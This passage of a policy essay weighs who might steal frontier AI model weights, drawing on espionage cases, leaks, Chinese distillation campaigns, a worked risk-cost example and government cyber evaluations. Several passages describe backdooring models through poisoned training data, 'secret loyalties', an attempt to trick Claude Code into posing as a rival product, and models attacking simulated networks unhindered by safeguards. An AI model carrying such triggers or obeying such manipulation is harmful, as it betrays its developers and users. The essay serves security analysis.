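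There is less evidence of Chinese spying on AI companies in particular. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets, but Arnold and Mahmood both also rely on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI whose most alarming claims come from unnamed insiders. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies are inside them. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Coxon worked on training models rather than catching spies, so his figure is an informed guess at best. But given what China has done in other industries, its intelligence services have very likely at least tried to get inside AI companies.

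In September 2026, after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common practice that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, though Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) notes that she had not read the specific reports.

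These denials are little evidence about spying, because they respond to a charge of distillation, which the Commerce Ministry defends at least as much as it denies. Most governments would also deny espionage whether or not they were guilty. The American charge is also weaker than the hawks' version. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* quotes the advisory's claim that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", while Mahmood writes of a coordinated, state-backed campaign. A government can know what a company is doing without directing it, and a company that acts alone is a much weaker attacker than the Ministry of State Security.

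### Trade secrets and sabotage

Hawks want to protect algorithmic insights as well as weights, and Mahmood's list of trade secrets also includes the knowledge of how to run a huge data centre. A rival can get some of these secrets legally by hiring people who know them, even if the company keeps every spy off its servers. Aschenbrenner says a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the secrets, and he heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them.

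The hawks therefore discuss insiders nearly as much as hackers, but they mostly mean insiders whom Beijing might recruit or coerce. Mahmood points to a Chinese law that obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and concludes that Chinese researchers abroad have little choice. The law shows what Beijing could demand, but not how often it does so or how many people comply. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that some at a House hearing in June cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The hawks hardly mention American employees who want to publish a model on principle.

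Mahmood also fears sabotage, because China could catch up by slowing the United States down. Hackers might delete the saved copies of a half-trained model, put subtle bugs in the training code or knock data centres offline. They might also poison a model by planting text where its developer will collect training data. One Western researcher spent almost nothing to do this to DeepSeek, altering text in public code repositories to give its R1 model a hidden trigger that bypassed its safeguards. In a separate experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not grow with model size. Mahmood worries that Chinese agents could also give an American model a secret loyalty to Beijing, which would be especially dangerous in the Pentagon's planning or targeting systems.

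The evidence for these threats is uneven. Researchers have shown that they can plant simple triggers, but Mahmood himself describes the more sophisticated secret loyalties as something they have theorised. His point about cost is better supported, since a state can plainly afford a method that a lone researcher can. Deleting files and disabling data centres require no new science. Hendrycks and colleagues think threats of such sabotage may restrain both superpowers, but hawks see the sabotage as another way to lose the lead.

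China hawks pay much less attention to criminals. The main methods Mahmood describes are all Chinese, and when Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026, they asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). This focus makes sense if the priority is America's lead over China. A gang with a few dozen rented chips might run a stolen model, but it could not equip an army with it or build its successor.

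### Does China want American models?

Lohn thinks Americans are too quick to assume that China wants what they want. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, whatever it takes, hoping it will replace large parts of the workforce and improve itself, while China is trying to get its AI widely used. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, which takes customers from American companies and reduces Washington's influence as the world's AI supplier.

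The Chinese government also distrusts American systems. Lohn notes that it blocks American AI services, and that as of April 2026 China had bought none of the American chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy, although smugglers had brought in billions of dollars' worth. Beijing may fear that the United States would cut it off in a crisis. It also knows that a model can carry its designers' views or hidden triggers, and would have noticed that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy Anthropic's product. A government with these worries would be reluctant to let a stolen American model run its ministries, but it might be more willing to use one against foreign computer networks.

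China's strategy of spreading its models widely seems to be working. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. This measure is imperfect because it misses both people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. But American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, calls the spread of Chinese models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

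If Lohn is right, China could do serious damage to American leadership without stealing any weights, and better protection against theft would not prevent it. Uren thinks the bigger risk is that China wins because its models are good enough and far cheaper, and he favours the joint report's proposal for a competitive American supply of open-weight models. That would serve the competition goal, but safety advocates would object to publishing any model capable enough to be dangerous.

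A country that competes on reach still has reasons to steal. Lohn himself says theft would help China's industry and undercut American companies. Stolen methods suit this purpose especially well, because they make good models cheaper to train. Stolen weights are harder to use openly, because the owner might recognise them if a Chinese company published them under its own name. They would be more useful for secret military or intelligence work. Lohn's account weakens the case for expecting an all-out operation against the weights more than the case for expecting ordinary industrial espionage.

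He also thinks the incentives to steal are changing. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its new model, Claude Mythos, from general sale because of the model's ability to find security flaws. As Lohn put it, China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. Withholding a model from general sale is the safest way to sell it, but this also prevents outsiders from distilling it, so theft may be the only way left to get it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of flaws that their models have found and nobody has yet fixed. Such a list would be easier to smuggle out than the weights because it is much smaller, and a hacking agency could use it the same day.

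The incentive to steal the model may be strongest in the first few months. 80,000 Hours says people expect China to have a model as good as Mythos within months. Anthropic also now sells Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards, so a Chinese laboratory that got around Anthropic's customer restrictions could test much of what the model can do without stealing it. But spies might value even a few months with the unrestricted version, because they could use it to find and exploit security flaws before anyone fixed them.

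Aschenbrenner and Lohn disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese leaders probably did not yet grasp how much artificial general intelligence would matter, and that companies only had to stay ahead of the spying as it grew. Mahmood cites an American intelligence assessment that China wants to dominate AI by 2030, though it might seek to do so through either reach or capability. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when it would make stealing American model weights a top priority. Arnold argues against waiting to find out, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months.

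### Other states and middlemen

To threaten the American lead through theft, a country needs good spies and the chips and researchers to use what they steal. Russia has the spies, and Arnold warns that its intelligence services could also steal secrets, but its AI industry is far smaller than China's. North Korea's hackers would probably use a stolen model to steal more money. Aschenbrenner compares the danger from Russia, North Korea and Iran to nuclear proliferation, which the United States tries to prevent even though it would still have the larger arsenal. That is a good reason to stop them, but it falls under the safety goal rather than national competition.

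The Gulf monarchies can afford plenty of American chips, but their intelligence services are much less formidable than China's or Russia's, and they have more to gain from buying American AI than from stealing it. A hawk would have less reason to fear a Gulf government's own ambitions than Chinese theft from a data centre on its territory. If an American company runs a frontier model in such a data centre, the weights there need the same protection as those in the United States.

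All these countries matter more to a hawk if they would pass a stolen model on to China. So do criminals with a model to sell, and Lohn notes that China already buys data from commercial vendors as well as stealing it. A consistent hawk would judge a theft by a gang or a Russian agency by how likely the model is to reach China. That chance may be small if a gang only wants a ransom. If someone puts the weights on the internet, China is almost certain to get the model, because Chinese laboratories can download it.

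## Who has attacked frontier AI companies so far?

Safety advocates and hawks both predict who will steal frontier models, but the public record is only a partial test of their predictions because hardly any of it concerns the theft of a leading model's weights. Employees have copied documents and allegedly recorded meetings, outsiders have obtained messages and code, and Chinese companies have imitated American models by sending them millions of questions.

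| Case | What the attacker got | How it came to light | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Google learned of his Chinese start-up and searched his account activity | Prosecutors alleged intent to benefit China; a judge found too little evidence |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer, 2026 (he denies the charge) | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings | OpenAI found a hidden recorder | Contacts with Saudi officials, but no spying charge |
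| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The full weights | Someone published them | None known |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of their technology | The press reported it a year later | None known |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code, but no weights | The code was online for anyone to find | None; Anthropic released it by mistake |
| Distillation campaigns, since at least late 2024 | Answers from American models | AI companies and American agencies announced them | Chinese government "likely" aware, according to the agencies |

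### A Google engineer with a start-up in China

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding took no model weights, but he did take knowledge of how to build and run the machines that train models, which is on Mahmood's list of secrets worth protecting.

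Ding had access through his job, so he didn't need to hack anything. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look like Ding was in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

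Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases involve behaviour similar to Ding's, but not quite as blatant. Even so, Google didn't notice Ding's year of uploads until about 19 months after the first one. The 2024 indictment says it discovered them only after learning, in late December 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

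In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage, the more serious charge, requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of such proof but upheld the other seven, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

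The timing of the evidence seems to have mattered. Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. Ding did apply to a government talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard, but he applied in late 2023, months after he had finished copying.

Judge Chhabria found Linwei Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing on 1 September he called it systematic and brazen. He sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient.

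The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

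The case partly fits the hawks' view, since a Chinese national took American AI secrets to help a company in China. But it does not show that Chinese intelligence recruited him, and the espionage charges did not require proof that it had. He looks more like an entrepreneur who stole technology to build a business. A hawk could reasonably reply that Beijing has no need to recruit such people if its talent plans and investors reward them for bringing American technology.

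### The recorder behind the television

The second insider case also involves a foreign national, but from Saudi Arabia, a country hawks rarely mention. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead at OpenAI, allegedly hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, he had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port, and OpenAI found it two days later. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison.

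The recording had probably been going on for longer than the two days it took OpenAI to find the device. Prosecutors say he had more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop and had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, at least one of them between OpenAI and a foreign government (Financial Times, cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*). Two days is only 48 hours, so if both accounts are right, he must have made most of the recordings before he planted the device that OpenAI found. He also allegedly made transcripts with AI, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

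Much circumstantial evidence points towards Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, an unnamed member of the royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in the kingdom. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh before his arrest. The day after the arrest, his wife and baby left the United States on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. Investigators also say he asked one of OpenAI's internal tools about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company.

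Yet in November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. A week later one of them said his computer contained trade-secret material. Both statements can be true, because an engineering lead would have some such material for his work. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" for now, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

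OpenAI says it has no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data (UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune). A microphone in a meeting room would be of little use to someone who wanted the weights, and even the best protection for the weights would not have stopped it. If Alfozan was helping anyone, his searches suggest they wanted to know about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia. That would fit a government that hopes to buy American AI and wants to know what the seller says in private.

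Prosecutors have not named a sponsor, and there may not have been one. But Saudi officials have used an employee of an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had worked at Twitter, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform.

### Leaks and outside hackers

The clearest case of model weights leaking did not involve a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. The weakness was the number of people Meta had trusted with the weights, since any of them could leak the file without getting past Meta's own security.

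RAND counts one or two leading models as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, and LLaMA is presumably one of them. The leak seems to have mattered little to Meta, which published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, a few months later. It mattered more as evidence for safety advocates' claim that weights become easier to use once the public has them, because hobbyists were soon running and modifying LLaMA on their own computers. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since LLaMA was much less capable than today's models.

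In early 2023, another outsider hacked into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, the New York Times reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told their staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

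OpenAI may have been right about who the hacker was, but its belief is weak evidence, and it did not ask the FBI to check. The theft also supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point that insights are hard to confine. OpenAI could keep its models off its messaging system, but its researchers still had to talk to each other. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later fired, used the intrusion to argue that the company was not doing enough to keep out foreign spies.

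In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The code did not include the weights of the underlying models, but it showed competitors how Anthropic gets useful work out of those models. It also revealed the routine for poisoning copycat models that Lohn thinks Beijing would have noticed. A well-funded spy agency might have spent months trying to get these files, but the leak let it download them without an attack.

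### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation campaigns are the best-documented Chinese operations against American AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account might not look suspicious. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a memo to government departments.

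In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the American government's most detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

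American companies restrict access from China, so the six allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route stopped working, their software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

Better protection for the weights would not stop any of this, because the companies were using the product in roughly the way customers do. Even if its weights were perfectly secure, a developer that sold the model's answers could still lose ground to competitors through distillation, so it has to watch its customers to prevent this.

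The agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, and sharing information with other companies, since a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. That might work better than a ban, which alerts distillers that they need to switch accounts. But the agencies say the Chinese companies already check for such tampering. A developer that suspected the wrong customer would also be secretly giving that customer worse answers.

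The advisory's details deserve some caution. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, so the agencies may mean the later versions and have the period wrong. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for free.

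These slips cast little doubt on the campaigns, which Anthropic had already reported from its own records. They cast more doubt on the claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, which the agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Scale is hard to interpret. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of them. But developers use a stronger model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can make a big difference. Distillation could therefore be very important to these companies, but it isn't possible to tell from the number of tokens.

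The advisory also does not show that Beijing, which calls the charge groundless, ordered the campaigns. A hawk may not care much who gave the order, since the campaigns help Chinese AI either way. But buying subscriptions through resellers takes none of the skills needed to break into a data centre, so the campaigns are poor evidence about what Chinese intelligence could do.

### How much does the silence about stolen weights mean?

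This record does not establish that insiders and distillers are the main threats, or that China has not stolen any frontier weights, because the public hears about an attack only if someone detects it and then someone reveals it. RAND's national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and nobody can count the attacks that went undetected.

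Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each state theft of weights has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. If states had carried out ten such thefts, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that the public had heard of none. With 50 thefts, that chance falls to about 8 percent, so hearing of none would become surprising only after a few dozen. This calculation assumes that each theft is equally likely to come out and that one revelation does not lead to others, but it shows why the lack of known cases is such weak evidence about whether Chinese spies have stolen weights.

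The same lack of public reports is stronger evidence about people who would publish the weights, because everyone can see a published model and the public record of such leaks should be nearly complete. That record contains LLaMA and perhaps one other leading model, but no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Either few employees and hackers have wanted to publish one, or the companies have stopped them. This is mildly reassuring for safety advocates, although companies have had models this dangerous for only a short time.

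Criminals fall in between. An extortionist usually has to threaten publication, which gives somebody a chance to reveal the theft. If each such theft had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of ten all staying secret would be about one in a thousand. But a victim that paid quickly might keep the theft secret, and a gang that sold the weights to a government would have no reason to announce it.

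The known cases are also a poor guide to how common each kind of attacker is. The FBI can arrest an engineer in California much more easily than a hacker in Beijing, so insiders will dominate the court cases even if hackers steal more. Courts demand a lot of proof before they find that a state was involved, so Chhabria's ruling that the evidence against Ding was insufficient doesn't mean that China had no part in the theft.

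Too few attacks become public, but when one does, officials have tended to make it sound more like state espionage than the evidence later supported. After Ding's trial, a senior FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", a claim that went further than the charges and that the judge did not uphold on review. After Alfozan's arrest, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Weeks later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage.

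The unnamed insiders in Gladstone AI's report go much further, claiming that weights are already stolen regularly. Employees could well know about thefts that their companies had kept secret, as OpenAI's staff knew about the forum intrusion for a year before the public did. But outsiders cannot tell whether Gladstone's sources saw evidence of a theft or only assumed that thefts had happened because security was so poor.

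The distillation campaigns are some evidence against Gladstone's claim. If Chinese companies had the weights of Claude or GPT, they could run the models themselves and collect as many answers as their chips allowed, without thousands of fake accounts. They would also get more detailed data on how the models generate each word than any customer sees. But the advisory describes campaigns that continued into mid-2026, so the companies it names probably do not have regular access to stolen weights.

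That argument is weaker against Chinese intelligence agencies, which might steal a model and refuse to share it. A commercial laboratory given the model could reveal the theft by releasing a product too similar to the original, which an agency that wanted the model for hacking would want to avoid. China's shortage of chips might also make it cheaper to pay an American company for the model's answers than to run a stolen copy.

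AI companies have probably missed insiders who were more careful than Ding and Alfozan. Google took 19 months to find what Ding had copied, even though he bragged to investors about his experience with its technology. Alfozan, if the charge is true, recorded meetings for weeks before anyone found a device. Neither seems to have been trained as a spy. An intelligence service could teach an employee to copy less at a time and stay away from investor conferences.

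Full answers to Khanna's letter would show whether the public has heard about most of the attempts to steal model weights that companies detect, or only a small fraction. But a company that reported no attempts might be worse at detecting them.

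## When do the two goals rank the same attackers differently?

Full answers to Khanna would help with only half of a company's problem. They might improve its estimate of how likely each attacker is to succeed, but to decide whom to stop first it also has to judge how much harm would follow. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them:

*yearly risk from an attacker = chance of a successful theft in a year × harm if that attacker succeeds*

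The two goals give people a reason to disagree about how much harm an attacker would do, but not about how likely the attack is to succeed. A gang's chance of getting past a laboratory's defences is the same whether the person estimating it worries about pandemics or about competition with China. Hawks and safety advocates may still estimate that chance differently, but that disagreement is about evidence, and a well-documented break-in could change either side's mind.

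### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented, including the prices further down.

| Attacker | Chance of theft in a year | Harm, safety goal | Risk, safety goal | Harm, competition goal | Risk, competition goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| An insider who publishes the weights | 2% | 100 | 2.0 | 80 | 1.6 |
| The Chinese state | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 100 | 20 |

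A harm score of 100 means the worst theft by that goal's own standard, so scores can't be compared across the two goals. The scores roughly follow the arguments each side makes. Safety advocates fear publication most, while hawks care about criminals mainly as possible suppliers to China. Under the national-competition goal, publication scores a little lower than a secret Chinese theft because Americans would know about it at once.

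The Chinese state comes first under both goals. The safety advocate gives it the lowest harm score of the three attackers but still ranks it first, because it is four times as likely to succeed as the criminals and ten times as likely as the insider. It would fall behind the insider, whose risk is 2.0, only if its harm score dropped below 10. Hendrycks and colleagues might score it that low, since they expect superpowers to deter each other. Ladish, who fears that a thief would skip the safety work, would presumably score it well above 20. Safety advocates could therefore disagree about which attacker comes first, and those who share Ladish's view would agree with the hawks.

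### What should the company buy next?

The worst attacker may also be the most expensive to stop. Suppose a $50 million programme would halve the risks from criminals and the insider, while halving the risk from the Chinese state would cost $500 million.

Under the safety goal, the cheaper programme removes 1.75 points of risk (half of 1.5 plus half of 2.0), or 3.5 points per $100 million. The more expensive programme removes 2.0 points but costs ten times as much, so it removes only 0.4 points per $100 million. Under the competition goal, the cheaper programme removes 1.85 points per $100 million and the more expensive one removes 2.0. A safety advocate and a hawk could therefore agree that China is the biggest threat and still want to fund different programmes next, although the hawk's preference is slight.

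Risk removed per dollar is the right measure if the company has other good uses for any money left over. If it had exactly $500 million and nothing else to spend it on, even the safety advocate would do slightly better with the more expensive programme, which removes 2.0 points rather than 1.75. With $550 million, the company could buy both, and the two sides would disagree only about which to buy first.

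Small changes can reverse the hawk's choice. This table shows how much risk each programme removes per $100 million under the competition goal, with one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Cheaper programme | Dearer programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| The dearer programme costs $550 million | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| The Chinese state's chance is 18% | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| The insider's chance is 2.5% | 2.25 | 2.00 |
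| The cheaper programme also lowers the Chinese state's chance to 19.9% | 2.05 | 2.00 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a theft this precisely. Even RAND's broad feasibility scores come from experts who mostly commented on only a minority of the attack routes. A hawk who believed the numbers in the example should treat the two programmes as about equally good value, and might reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as which the company could start sooner.

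The safety advocate's choice is much more robust. Even if the Chinese state were certain to steal the weights, the more expensive programme would remove only 2.0 points per $100 million, against 3.5 for the cheaper one. The figure is also 2.0 if the chance of theft stays at 20 percent but the harm score rises to 100, which would make a Chinese theft as bad as publication. Safety advocates who disagree about superpowers could therefore still agree on which programme to buy first. Their agreement does depend on a large difference in price. In the original example, the more expensive programme would become the better buy for the safety advocate if it cost less than about $57 million.

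Many people hold both goals. If they put both sets of harm scores on one scale, they would choose the cheaper programme unless they gave the competition goal more than about 95 percent of the weight. The cheaper programme scores much better than the other under the safety goal and only slightly worse under the competition goal.

These sums assume that the company can buy either programme without the other. This may well be false, because a state that cannot hack its way in can bribe the same employee a criminal would have bribed. If the $500 million programme achieves nothing without the $50 million one, the hawk must choose between the cheaper programme alone and both together for $550 million. Both together remove about 1.99 points per $100 million, so the hawk would still buy both. Everyone would then start with the cheaper programme, and the dispute would be about whether to spend the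 other $500 million at all.

### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

The harm scores should also fall as a model ages, because a thief gains only what they could not soon have got without stealing. A safety advocate cares about how long it will be before anyone can download an equally dangerous model, while a hawk cares about how long China would take to build one.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures both delays with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. This estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better,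 so an open model could count as having caught up while scoring somewhat lower. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points suggests a slightly longer lag of about seven months, since it averaged 8 points and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the index leaves some of them out. The second reason matters particularly for theft, because a thief might take an unreleased model.

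For China, Epoch AI gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Those data stop around the end of 2025, but later estimates are similar:

- Epoch's scores from May 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, a little below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.
- CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.
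- DeepSeek itself admitted to a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thinks the gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up work on their next models.

Estimates of the US lead over China vary. In mid-2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that China had largely erased it (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the lead might have collapsed. But government testers soon found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In October the best open model on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese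 company Z.ai. It matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. About half a year therefore still seems a reasonable estimate for both delays, at least for the skills that make theft most worrying.

If China is seven months behind, it gains seven months by stealing a model on release day but only four by stealing it three months later. If harm falls in proportion, the hawk's harm score for a Chinese theft drops from 100 to about 57 over those three months, and the more expensive programme then removes only about 1.1 points per $100 million. This is a reason to protect new models before old ones, but it doesn't change the ranking of attackers if all the harm scores fall at the same rate.

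Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China and the general public currently catch up at about the same time. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models to themselves, the hawk's scores would fall faster than the safety advocate's.

A few months can also matter more than this simple decline suggests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the lag as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A leak on release day would take that time away. For hacking, UK AISI measured the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against assuming that the lag is the same for other dangerous skills.

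Some harms from model theft last even after similar models become public. If a terrorist group used a stolen model to make a pathogen in the second month, the release of a similar model in the seventh would not undo the harm. In the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes, even a small head start would grow with time. And if governments agreed to stop developers from publishing dangerous models, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, security against theft would become more valuable, because leaked weights would stay uniquely dangerous for much longer.

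### How much does AI help weaker attackers?

The chances of theft are changing too, because attackers can use AI. UK AISI measures this with simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of its simulated networks. According to The Decoder, the new version solved the second, which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

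*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished it in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

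One success in ten is weak evidence, because the true success rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The average number of steps is a better measure, and by that measure Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

The same tests help show what a gang would gain by stealing a frontier model instead of downloading a free one. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief would have than to what a customer gets. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. The difference was even larger in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where the best models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. For now, a stolen model would be a much better hacking tool than any free one, though open models may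 reach the same level within months.

Amateurs can already afford to run free models. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. RAND's weakest grade of attacker has at most $1,000, which would pay for about 20 attempts with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, at around $1,000 each. An amateur with that budget can now get from a model a fair amount of the expertise that RAND assumed they would lack.

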